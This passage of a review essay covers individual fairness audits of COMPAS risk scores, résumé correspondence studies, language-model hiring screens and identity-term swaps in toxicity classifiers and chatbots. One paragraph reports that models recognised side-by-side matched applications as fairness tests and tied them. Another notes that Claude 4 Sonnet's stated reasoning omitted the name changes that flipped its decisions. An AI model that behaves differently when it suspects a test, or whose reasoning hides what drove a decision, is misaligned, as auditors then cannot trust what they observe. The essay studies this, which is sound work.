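Prior record could be a proxy for race, and the audit would miss it, just as the matched-pair check of the lender missed postcode. Criminal history matters a great deal in these models. When Xue and colleagues relaxed the penalty from its strongest setting, the first variable to enter the model was whether the person had any prior crimes. COMPAS relies on criminal history too. Its report on Eric Loomis, the defendant in the Wisconsin case, listed 12 earlier arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Arrest counts depend on policing as well as conduct, so if police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, two people with the same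 conduct can have different counts, and this audit never compares them.

In *Technical Report*, Xiong and Gao (2026) analyze the same data but assume that race, sex and age can affect reoffending both directly and through prior record and type of charge. They simulate how the outcome changes when one of these attributes changes and its effects pass through the rest of the record. On their measure, which runs from 0 to 1, age accounts for 0.128 of the variation in reoffending, race for 0.050 and sex for 0.034. A matched-pair audit holds prior record fixed by design, and they warn that holding it fixed would block one of the routes from race to the outcome and understate the role of race.

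These figures do not show that prior record is an unfair proxy. The scores combine the direct and indirect routes, depend on the assumed causal structure, and describe recorded outcomes rather than a model's decisions. To test for an unfair proxy, an auditor would have to specify how much of a difference in prior arrests to discount.

### Whether gender belongs in the metric

Xue and colleagues treat race and gender alike, although people disagree much more about using gender in risk scores than about using race. In *Loomis*, the best-known case on the question, the trial judge mentioned Eric Loomis's high COMPAS scores, among other reasons, when ruling out probation. Loomis argued that using the scores violated his right to due process, partly because COMPAS takes gender into account.

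The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument. Both sides appeared to accept that men reoffend at higher rates than women on average, and the court reasoned that a tool that did not account for gender would misclassify both. It concluded that using gender "promotes accuracy" and so benefits defendants as well as the justice system. It also found that Loomis had not shown the judge relied on gender in sentencing him. The judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

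The decision is narrower than a general approval of gender as an input. Loomis cited *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down different minimum ages for men and women buying beer, despite statistics offered in support. That case was decided on equal protection grounds, but Loomis made no equal protection claim, so the Wisconsin court did not decide whether the use of gender would survive one. The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required reports to warn of the tool's limitations.

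The court also did not establish how COMPAS uses gender. Loomis said that it counted gender as a risk factor. The state said that men and women took the same assessment, and that the tool then compared each person with others of their own gender. Either method violates the zero-distance condition for gender, but they affect a matched pair in opposite directions. If being male is a risk factor, the man gets the higher score. If the tool ranks people within their gender, and women usually have lower raw scores, the woman gets the higher score because the same raw score ranks higher among women than among men.

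Taken alone, the court's accuracy argument for using sex could also justify using race, which accounts for more of the variation in reoffending in the Florida data than sex does. The difference between men and women also varies between groups. In Xiong and Gao's regression on race, sex and age, which left out prior record, women's odds of reoffending were about 46% lower than men's among Black defendants aged 25 to 45, but only about 4% lower among white defendants of the same age. A tool that lowered every woman's estimated risk by the same amount could therefore be right on average and still be wrong about many women.

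US constitutional law provides a different reason to treat race and gender separately. Nguyen and colleagues explain that when a government treats people differently by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means. For sex, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must have an important interest and use means substantially related to it. An auditor could follow this distinction by using a metric in which a difference in race adds nothing to the distance between two people but a difference in gender does.

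That choice would change how we interpret the COMPAS audit. The 19 white men over 45 would no longer count as violations, because the model favours them only when their gender is changed to female. Dropping gender would no longer be an advantage of the regularised model, whose remaining violations come from race. Xue and colleagues report one statistic for race and gender combined, so readers cannot tell how much of the plain model's 0.06 would remain with race alone. Separate figures would have let readers on both sides of the dispute use the audit.

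### Gender in risk scores since *Loomis*

State rules still differ on using sex as a risk factor. In their review of US law, Nguyen and colleagues found that regulations in Pennsylvania and California list it, while those in Illinois and Oregon do not. New Jersey law bars pretrial release recommendations that discriminate by gender, which they read as a clear stance against using it. That reading is disputable because the passage they quote does not mention inputs, and they treat similar wording in an Illinois statute as a rule about group outcomes. A defender of COMPAS could also argue, as the Wisconsin court did, that using gender makes the recommendations more accurate for women. Nguyen and colleagues found no statute or regulation that requires individual fairness for these tools, although the US Supreme Court has long described equal protection as treating similarly situated people alike.

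The federal prison system openly uses different scoring forms for men and women in its risk tool, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs). The score sheets published by NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, also give separate cut-offs for men and women as of May 2022. PATTERN was still in use in 2025, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland listed its factors, including a criminal history score and a history of violence, in *Charles Gatson v. Warden Carter*. To test a matched pair for gender, an auditor would have to enter the same answers on both forms and compare the resulting risk categories. The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, objected to racial and gender biases in PATTERN in its *Comment Letter to Department of Justice* and asked the department to suspend the tool until it had dealt with the biases.

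Public opinion does not settle the matter either. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) showed 234 participants pairs of Maryland defendants with similar criminal histories but opposite risk predictions. Some participants also saw the defendants' race, sex or age. Participants judged the different predictions fair 54.0% of the time without this information and 54.2% of the time when they saw sex. Seeing race or age made no statistically significant difference. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a similarity metric should include sex and age but ignore race.

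The experiment gives little support for treating race and sex differently, since neither had a detectable effect. The study bases the distinction on two other arguments, that men are more often violent and that almost everyone would call it unfair if two defendants identical except for race got opposite predictions. The second argument assumes the zero-distance condition for race, but the study doesn't apply that condition to sex. When the researchers asked which features a risk tool should use, only 17.5% of participants chose sex. Many people may therefore accept that men and women differ in risk and still not want a tool to score them differently.

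## Résumés: changing only the name

The COMPAS records state each defendant's race and gender, but American résumés rarely state either. Researchers who want a matched pair of job applications therefore change the applicant's name. They send employers fictitious applications under names that suggest different groups and count the replies. Social scientists call this a correspondence study, and Xue and colleagues regard their kind of audit as the same method applied to a model.

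An auditor can submit one record to a model twice, changing only the name, and compare the outputs. But an employer who received the same résumé twice under different names would probably notice, so researchers running a correspondence study send each employer several different résumés of similar quality and assign the names at random. Over thousands of applications, the résumés under each kind of name are equally good on average, so a clear gap in replies must come from the names. The study can't show which individual rejections the names caused, because an employer may have preferred another résumé for its contents.

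### What employers did

The best-known correspondence study is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). In 2001 and 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. They usually sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés, with a distinctively Black name on one résumé in each pair and a distinctively white name on the other. Of the 4,870 résumés, those with white names got a callback 9.65% of the time and those with Black names 6.45%. The difference of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the benefit of eight more years of experience.

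The gap was wider among the stronger candidates. A better résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, an increase that could be due to chance. An employer who was merely unsure whether Black applicants had the necessary skills should have responded more to evidence of those skills.

In the results for individual advertisements, about 8.4% of employers called back more white applicants than Black ones, and 3.5% did the reverse. Some employers in each group may simply have liked one résumé better, so the study can't establish whether a particular employer discriminated. The evidence of discrimination is the difference between the two percentages.

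In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters solved part of this problem by applying to the same companies many times. They sampled up to 125 entry-level jobs at each of 108 large firms, with each firm's jobs all in different counties. They sent most jobs four pairs of applications, with one Black and one white name in each pair. Across roughly 84,000 applications, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black names, using a method that should result in about one false identification among them at most.

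Gender produced a different pattern. Men and women had almost the same contact rate overall because some firms favoured men, others favoured women, and these preferences cancelled out in the average. The gap typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from firm to firm. A regulator who looked only at the overall rates would have concluded that gender made no difference, even though it affected applicants at many firms.

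### Language models as recruiters

Many employers now use software to screen job applications, and some of it relies on large language models. An auditor can test such a model with matched pairs of applications that are identical except for the name.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 14 models. They took about 6,000 real American job postings, wrote four pairs of profiles for each, and asked every model whether to offer each candidate a phone interview, yes or no. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, with names from the lists used in the two employer studies. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, approved profiles with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names, almost exactly the gap that Kline and colleagues found among employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to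 3.0 points, though two of those results are no longer significant after a correction for testing many models. GPT-3.5-turbo was also the only model that favoured men. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

These gaps are differences between group averages. Gao and colleagues also report how many pairs received different decisions, which checks the zero-distance condition more directly. The table gives these counts for five models, along with the share of all pairs calculated from each count.

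| Model | Released | Approval rate, white minus Black (points) | Only the white name approved | Only the Black name approved | Pairs decided differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |
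| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |

GPT-oss-120b has no significant racial gap, but it treated the two résumés differently in twice as many pairs as GPT-3.5-turbo did. Gemma-4-31B has a significant gap but treated them differently in the fewest pairs. An auditor would therefore rank GPT-oss-120b ahead of Gemma by average gap but behind it by number of violations.

Some of these differences may have nothing to do with race. GPT-oss-120b approved only 13% of profiles, and it rejected more than 40% of its approved white-named profiles when they carried the Black name. It rejected approved Black-named profiles about as often when they carried the white name, so the model may just be erratic. Gao and colleagues treat its answers as repeatable because they set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. But Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*,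 warn that a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers. An auditor could separate these explanations by submitting each profile twice under the same name, and then under two names from the same group. If the decision changes under the same name, the cause is randomness. If it changes just as often between two white names as between a white and a Black name, the model is responding to names but not to race.

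### Audits that found almost nothing

Vohra and Ravikiran tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 12 invented profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and submitted each one under 40 names, five for each gender in four racial or ethnic groups. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes/no decisions, and ranked sets of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, applications with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with white names, and the gap in yes/no decisions was 0.2 percentage points, well within chance.

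Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial gaps to the triage rankings to check that their method could have found a bias. They recovered the larger gaps accurately but could not reliably distinguish the smallest from zero. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against large biases in these tests than against small ones.

Showing matched applications side by side also caused a problem. The models ranked all four applications in a set equal every time when only the names differed, and did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. When asked what such a request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, so these ties are little evidence of how a model treats ordinary applications. Submitting applications separately is the safer design, because the models never brought up such a test unprompted when they saw one application at a time.

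In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) likewise report little or no name-based bias in four models, using 210 résumés and 14 job descriptions. The names they tested covered race and ethnicity and included Indian surnames associated with constitutionally protected castes. But the order in which they presented two résumés significantly changed which one a model chose.

### Realistic instructions brought the bias back

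The models in these audits received fairly simple prompts. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started with similar ones and then added details a real employer might include. They used about 110 real IT résumés, changed the names, and told the models in several ways not to discriminate. With the simple prompts, the racial gap in interview rates was under two percentage points for all four open models they tested.

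They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B went from a 2-point gap to an 11-point gap in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Asking these commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the instructions said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that last test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Across all the tests, the largest gaps were about 12 points, and whenever a gap appeared it favoured Black candidates and women.

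The gap stayed about the same after Karvonen and Marks removed one possible explanation for its direction, the phrases praising diversity in Meta's description of its culture. They also could not find the cause in the models' written reasoning. In one test, they examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. An auditor who read the explanations without submitting the matched résumé would have found nothing wrong.

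These experiments simplify hiring, since they mostly left out detailed job descriptions, and they used models that are now more than a year old. But they show that a model can pass a matched-pair audit under one set of instructions and fail under another, so an auditor needs the employer's actual prompt as well as its model.

### Why the audits disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the age of the models. Gao and colleagues gave every model the same profiles and still found opposite gaps in GPT-3.5-turbo and several later models. They suspect that the training developers use to adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from text pushed the newer models away from the old bias and sometimes past neutrality. That is plausible, but their evidence for the earlier period comes from a single model.

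The studies also differ in how many applications were close calls. A name can change a yes/no decision only if the application is near the cut-off. Vohra and Ravikiran had 12 hiring profiles, and if most were clearly strong or clearly weak, few decisions could have changed. Gao and colleagues used thousands of combinations of profile and job. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, the instruction to accept only the top 10% may also have made more candidates borderline by moving the cut-off.

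Averages can also hide opposite effects. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment by An and colleagues (2025) that found higher scores for women's names but lower scores for Black men's names at comparable qualifications. If a model favours Black women and penalises Black men, an audit that combines the two groups may find almost no racial gap. Separate results for each combination of race and gender would show both effects.

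Matching errors can make a model look biased when it isn't. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side experiments, a scheduling error paired Black names with weaker applications, and Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower. When they compared the same applications under both kinds of name, the difference shrank to 0.01. They also found no reversal between rating and ranking in hiring, lending or triage. They had suspected that models favour minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalise them when ranking them, as earlier work on charitable aid had reported.

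### What a name tells the reader

All of these tests use a name to stand for race or gender, but a name can also suggest religion, social class or a family's recent migration. A name that was fashionable in one decade can suggest the applicant's age. Of these other signals, researchers have studied class most, because an employer who rejects Lakisha might be reacting to her presumed poverty as well as her race.

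Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, asked 11,530 people in the United States about 1,000 names. On average, respondents assumed that people with Black or Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with white or Asian names. One survey also gave each person's highest qualification, and respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class than equally qualified people with white names. The difference was much smaller for people with Ivy League degrees.

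Bertrand and Mullainathan considered this problem and thought it minor. They looked up the average education of mothers who gave their children each name, and found that it had little relationship to the callback rate. However, Crabtree and colleagues point out that employers may not know the real backgrounds of people with a given name, so mothers' education is a poor guide to what employers assume. Bertrand and Mullainathan's other argument is stronger. They assigned addresses at random, and applicants from wealthier neighbourhoods got more callbacks, but the benefit was no greater for Black names. If employers had been rejecting Black applicants because they presumed them to be poor, an address in a wealthier neighbourhood should have helped those applicants more.

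Kline and colleagues tested whether the choice of first name mattered among names of the same race and gender, and found no significant effect. They conclude that the names mainly conveyed race and gender. This is good evidence that a few unusual names did not drive the result. It is weaker evidence against a class effect, because employers might assume a lower class for all distinctively Black names alike. The surveys by Crabtree and colleagues suggest that many people do assume this, since respondents rated most of the white names higher than most of the Black ones.

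The uncertainty about class matters less for an individual fairness audit than for a study of racism. If the auditor thinks that neither race nor presumed class should affect an application, two résumés that differ only in the name belong at distance zero, and a different decision is a violation whether the employer inferred race or class from the name. The auditor needs to separate race from class only to call the violation racial discrimination, or to claim that the employer would have treated a Black applicant with another name the same way.

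### How auditors choose the names

Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth certificates to find names that were much more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested, and dropped names that people did not associate with the intended race. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, for example, although far more Black than white families used them. Without the survey, some employers would have mistaken a "Black" applicant for a white one, and the measured gap would have been too small.

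Kline and colleagues added names from North Carolina speeding tickets, requiring that more than 90% of the people with each name belong to one race. They combined first names and surnames into about 500 full names for each race and gender, which limits the influence of any one name. Both studies chose names common among people born in the 1970s, so that names from different groups would suggest similar ages. Kline and colleagues also gave each applicant a date of birth, so employers had less reason to guess age from the name.

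Names chosen to avoid signalling class may also signal race less clearly. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found that people were less likely to recognise names such as Jalen and Nia, which highly educated Black mothers favour, as Black. They more readily recognised names such as DaShawn and Tanisha, which are more common among less educated Black mothers. An auditor who uses Jalen may therefore find no racial gap because the employer did not realise that Jalen was Black. It is safer to use both kinds of name and report the results separately.

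Stating race directly would avoid this problem, but it would look odd on most résumés. Bertrand and Mullainathan considered mentioning membership of a minority organisation and decided that this might reveal even more than a name. Audits of language models have a further uncertainty, because auditors generally choose names by how people perceive them, and a model may associate the same names with something else. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that they did not measure this.

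### Removing the name does not remove the information

An employer whose model fails a name-swap audit could delete names before the model sees the applications. The model would then pass any such audit automatically. Karvonen and Marks tested whether race could still affect the result by adding membership of a college alumni network to anonymised résumés. They assigned some applicants to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, and others to Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly white. They chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities. The models favoured the applicants from Howard and Morehouse.

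A college also conveys prestige and academic focus, so the gap between colleges alone does not prove that the models inferred race. Karvonen and Marks have better evidence from the open models' internal calculations. In each model, they found a pattern that distinguished applicants identified as Black from those identified as white, and they adjusted it to a midpoint for every applicant. They derived this pattern from a separate set of invented scenarios, yet the adjustment also greatly reduced the gap between colleges. That would be surprising if the models had been responding only to prestige.

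### Neutralising a whole set of proxies

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, published in August 2026, extends the name swap to any number of features. The auditor first divides an application into merit features, which may affect the decision, and protected proxies, which may not. The proxies include race and gender themselves. The auditor then changes every proxy to the value typical of the privileged group, leaves the merit features alone, and submits the application again. If s(x) is the original score and x₀ is the changed application, the measured bias is

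Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x₀).

A negative result means the proxies lowered the applicant's score. The method flags the decision if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off.

The paper tests this on logistic regressions trained on census income data and on the COMPAS data, not on real job applications. In the income data, where a predicted high income stands in for being shortlisted, the method flagged 8% of decisions. One rejected person scored 28.1 but would have scored 66.3 and passed with the proxies neutralised. The accompanying explanation attributes 9.8 points of the difference to gender, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race. These total only about 21.5 of the 38 points, probably because the explanation uses a simplified linear version of the model.

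As noted earlier, the method supposedly needs no similarity metric, but choosing the proxies amounts to deciding who is similar. The metric behind that decision is easy to write down. Put two applications at distance zero if they have the same merit features, and at infinite distance if they do not. Suppose that x and x′ have the same merit features but different proxies. Neutralising the proxies turns both into the same application, x₀. If this never changes a score, then

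s(x) = s(x₀) = s(x′),

so the model treats the two alike, as the metric requires. Conversely, a model that is fair under this metric must give x and x₀ the same score, because they are at distance zero. Passing the audit and being individually fair under the metric are therefore the same thing. The method does spare the auditor from choosing weights or a tolerance, which is a real advantage.

In the paper's experiments, the choice of proxies determines which people count as similar. In the income data, being over 40 is a protected proxy, so two people who differ only in this respect count as similar. In the COMPAS data, age is a merit feature, so there is no limit on how differently a model may treat people of different ages. Gender is protected in the first experiment but not in the second. These choices may be reasonable, since US employment law protects workers over 40 and many people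 accept age as a factor in predicting crime. But people who reject these choices disagree about who should count as similar.

The reported accuracy cannot settle such a disagreement. The paper gives the method a score of 0.963 out of 1 for detecting biased decisions, but it defines a biased decision as one that changes when the auditor neutralises the chosen proxies. The score is therefore evidence that large changes in points tend to accompany changed decisions, but not that the auditor chose the right proxies.

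The paper acknowledges that merit features can also carry information about race and gender. Reversing every flagged decision in the income data raised women's rate of favourable decisions from about 8% of men's to 45%, still far below the 80% that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. The paper attributes the remaining gap to features such as education and working hours, which it had classed as merit. Moving working hours to the list of proxies would probably narrow the gap further, but the model would then have to treat part-time and full-time workers alike if their other merit features were identical.

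An auditor faces the same choice with colleges on a real résumé. If the auditor treats the college as a proxy, graduates of any two colleges count as similar, even if the courses or entry standards are very different. If the auditor treats it as merit, the audit misses the preference for Howard and Morehouse. Karvonen and Marks avoided both problems by comparing only colleges they judged to be of similar standing. An auditor could build the same judgement into the metric by placing Howard and Georgetown close together and other colleges further apart, but would then have to defend each distance.

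## Comments and chatbot requests: when changing an identity word changes the meaning

Auditors of text systems build most of their matched pairs by identity-term substitution. They replace one term for a group, such as "gay" or "Muslim", with another, leave the rest of the text unchanged, and compare the outputs. An auditor can change the name on a résumé without changing what the rest of it means. But in a comment or a question, the group term is often part of what the writer means, so replacing it can turn a harmless remark into an insult or change the correct answer.

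### Replacing one word in a comment

Much of this work follows Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), who studied toxicity classifiers in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. These classifiers estimate how likely a comment is to be rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. The paper's baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Earlier research had traced such errors to the training data, where words like "gay" appear relatively often in toxic comments.

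For a comment x, let Φ(x) be the set of versions the auditor gets by swapping identity terms. A classifier f passes if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ for every x′ in Φ(x),

where δ is again the largest gap the auditor will accept. This is the ε-δ version of individual fairness with every swapped pair at distance zero. To compare classifiers, Garg and colleagues average the gaps over all versions of a comment and then over all comments. Suppose a comment scores 0.30 and its three swapped versions score 0.10, 0.40 and 0.90. The gaps are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.60, and their average is 0.30. The average is convenient, but it hides the worst pair.

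The baseline classifier had an average gap of 0.140 on short non-toxic comments and 0.241 on short toxic ones. The second figure is harder to interpret because some of those gaps may be justified.

### One pair that belongs at distance zero and one that doesn't

"Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" each state only that a group exists, and neither is an insult. The distance between them should therefore be zero, so the gap of 0.96 between their scores violates the fairness condition. The condition doesn't specify which score should change. When Garg and colleagues replaced every identity term with the same placeholder, the classifier gave both sentences 0.61. This satisfied the condition, but a website that removes comments scoring above 0.5 would have deleted both harmless sentences. When they instead penalised score gaps during training, both sentences scored 0.14.

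People on internet forums often use "gay" as an insult, but not "straight". Suppose a classifier gives "That's so gay" a score of 0.85 and "That's so straight" a score of 0.10. If the auditor sets the distance between the sentences to zero, the gap of 0.75 is a violation, and the website can remove it only by giving an insult and a harmless remark the same score. An auditor who thinks the classifier is right has to place the sentences at least 0.75 apart. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and warn that requiring equal scores for them can harm the more vulnerable group.

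In their experiment, the classifier with the strongest penalty missed 83 toxic comments that the baseline had caught, and caught 20 that the baseline had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had asymmetric substitutions. In those comments, the identity term made the comment toxic, and the penalty had trained the classifier to ignore it.

Garg and colleagues tried to avoid such pairs by focusing on comments that human raters had labelled non-toxic, since swapping a word in a harmless comment is less likely to produce an insult. They acknowledge that this rule fails for "black power", which becomes "white power". The rule also worked better for choosing audit pairs than for training. When they applied the penalty only to non-toxic comments, the average gap on toxic comments also fell, to 0.029, because the classifier had learned to represent the identity terms almost identically.

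Some substitutions produce nonsense. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025) found that automatic swaps turned "speak Dutch" into "speak Latina". They also tried keeping only versions that a language model rated at least as likely as the original, but this filter still let through ungrammatical sentences and a swap from "coming out as female" to "coming out as young".

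People can also disagree about a pair in which both sentences make sense. Bauer and colleagues argue that a fair classifier should rate "All Moroccans are troublemakers" and "All Dutch are troublemakers" as equally hateful, because the sentences have the same structure and are equally negative. But Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that an accusation does more harm when it matches a stereotype about its target. On that view, the sentence about Moroccans is worse if it repeats a common stereotype in the Netherlands. Before anyone can set the distance between the two sentences, the website has to decide whether the classifier should measure what a sentence says or the harm it does.

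### Asking people about each pair

Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, asked crowdworkers which pairs of comments deserve equal treatment. They started from a large collection of online comments and used three methods to change the group each one mentioned. The simplest was to replace words using lists. In style transfer, one model found the words that marked the group and another replaced them with words suited to a different group. They also asked GPT-3, an early large language model, to rewrite comments. Changing "Christians go to church" to "Jews go to temple" requires changing several words together, which style transfer and GPT-3 can do.

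A classifier trained to treat comments alike when they differ only by a simple word swap gave both comments the same verdict in 98.3% of new word-swap pairs, but in only 86.3% of the style-transfer pairs. A company could therefore pass an audit that uses one list of words and fail another that covers the same groups.

Crowdworkers judged 720 pairs of comments, with nine workers to each pair. The comments in each pair differed by a swap between male and female, Christian and Muslim, or Black and white. Workers said whether it would be unfair for a content moderator to delete one comment and keep the other.

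| How the pair was made | Answers that called different treatment unfair | Pairs where most workers gave that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | 85.9% | 97.5% |
| Style transfer | 85.2% | 96.2% |
| GPT-3 | 83.2% | 93.7% |

The majority vote makes opinion look more uniform than it was. About 15% of individual answers rejected equal treatment, but a majority rejected it for only about 4% of pairs. The workers had also passed a test on pairs that the researchers considered fairly obvious, so they may have agreed with one another more than the general public would.

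Agreement was lower on a second set of 500 pairs, drawn at random from all the pairs the three methods had produced. Five workers judged each pair, and the majority wanted equal treatment for 78.8% of them. This may be because the larger pool included swaps between different kinds of group. One comment began "You boys don't go fishing when you go on those vacations", and its counterpart began "You Hindus". Workers often rejected equal treatment for pairs like this, because addressing people as "you Hindus" can sound mocking. These workers also predicted what the average American would say instead of giving their own opinion, but that probably didn't lower agreement, since the two questions had produced almost identical answers in the first test.

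Workers could also give a one-way answer, that a moderator who deletes comment A should also delete comment B, but not the reverse. In the earlier example, a moderator who deletes "That's so straight" should also delete "That's so gay", but may delete the second and keep the first. No similarity metric can express this rule, because the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A. If that distance is zero, both comments must get the same score, and if it is larger, the scores may differ in either direction, so the classifier may rate the harmless comment as more toxic. An auditor who wants the one-way rule has to add it separately by requiring B's score to be at least as high as A's.

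Dorner and colleagues advise against using their labels directly in high-stakes moderation. The workers all lived in the United States, and they were neither experts in hate speech nor the people moderation affects most. A website could also combine the workers' answers differently, for example by requiring equal treatment whenever at least one person thinks it necessary.

### Requests where the group matters

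Chatbot requests need the same pair-by-pair judgement. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta built 2,582 pairs of requests that differ only in whether they mention a Black or a white person, or a woman or a man. A language model then sorted the pairs using a policy the researchers had developed with domain experts.

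| What the two requests need | Example | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same response | Cooking instructions for a Black or white user | 1,737 | 67% |
| Different responses | Notable female or male filmmakers | 379 | 15% |
| Either is acceptable | Advice before a blind date | 466 | 18% |

If these labels are right, an auditor who set every pair's distance to zero would forbid acceptable responses to about a third of the pairs. Demir and colleagues call the labels contestable, and their policy requires the same response to positively framed requests by default. A stricter or looser default would change the shares.

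Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 assume a model should treat all groups the same. They wrote questions for which that assumption gives the wrong answer. In one, a clothing shop bans headwear at work, and the model has to say which item the shop may forbid a job candidate to wear. The correct answer is a baseball cap, not a hijab, because US law requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for religious practice.

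Increasing the distance between such a pair only partly solves the problem, because it lets the model distinguish the cap from the hijab but doesn't require it to. The auditor also needs to know the correct answers. Wang and colleagues therefore combine questions that call for a distinction with an equal number that don't, and a model that always treats groups alike fails every question of the first kind. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models can often identify the relevant difference but default to equal treatment as a shortcut. Asking them to identify the difference before deciding improved their results. A model that takes this shortcut would do well in a matched-pair audit but still give bad legal advice.

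Jokes are harder to classify. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, asked five models to write jokes told by a member of one group about another, then reversed the roles. The largest gap was for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose refusal rate was 67.5 percentage points higher when a wealthy person mocked a poor one than when the roles were reversed. GPT-4o's was 43.8 points higher for a white person's joke about a Black person than for the reverse. Kim and colleagues treat these gaps as unfair because the models penalise the speaker's identity. They also note that people generally find it less acceptable to mock those with less power than those with more, and anyone who shares that view has a reason to treat the two requests as different. A testing protocol called *Qistas* (2026) would exclude such pairs from refusal tests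 if one version of the request is more legitimate than the other, but the auditor would still have to decide whether it is, and people disagree about that.

### What counts as the same answer

The difference in treatment is easy to calculate for a toxicity classifier, which returns one number, but the usual formula can mislead when applied to a chatbot's text. Suppose a model gives a female patient and a male patient the same medical advice but always refers to her as "she" and him as "he". No answer given to one patient could be given word for word to the other, so the total variation distance is 1, and an auditor who used it would report the worst possible violation because of a pronoun. The auditor therefore needs a second metric to measure how much two answers differ in the ways that matter.

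*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) describes CAFFE, a testing framework that shows how much depends on this second metric. CAFFE uses 1,508 pairs of stereotyped statements to generate matching prompts, such as one asking how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men and another asking the same about straight men. It then scores the similarity of the model's two answers, with 1 meaning identical, and records a "fairness bug" if the score is below a threshold.

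Parziale and colleagues tried three similarity measures on 10,858 pairs of prompts, with a threshold of 0.9. For GPT-4o mini, latent semantic analysis, which compares texts by the words that tend to occur together, flagged 75.05% of the pairs. A measure based on BERT, a language model that converts text into lists of numbers, never flagged more than 6.32%. An auditor testing the same model on the same prompts could therefore report bias in most pairs or in only a few, depending on the measure.

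They chose latent semantic analysis because it flagged the most pairs most consistently. This is a poor reason, since nobody had checked which pairs of answers were unfair, and a measure that flagged every pair would have ranked first. They similarly credit CAFFE for flagging many more cases than an earlier tool in two of three tasks.

The audit's result also depends on the threshold. Parziale and colleagues justify 0.9 by saying that fairness researchers commonly accept deviations of up to 0.1 from perfect equality. But a deviation of 0.1 in text similarity has no clear relation to a gap of 0.1 in, for example, approval rates. Their own worked example uses 0.7. In a later experiment, GPT-4o mini's answers to questions had a median similarity of 0.825, and 71.3% of the pairs failed at 0.9, but fewer than half would have failed at 0.7.

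Many of the prompts also ask about a group's experience, so good answers may well differ between groups. Parziale and colleagues acknowledge that not every difference in meaning is a fairness bug, and leave the final judgement to the human tester. Their failure rates are better read as the share of pairs to review than as the share of unfair answers.

### Comparing a swap with a paraphrase

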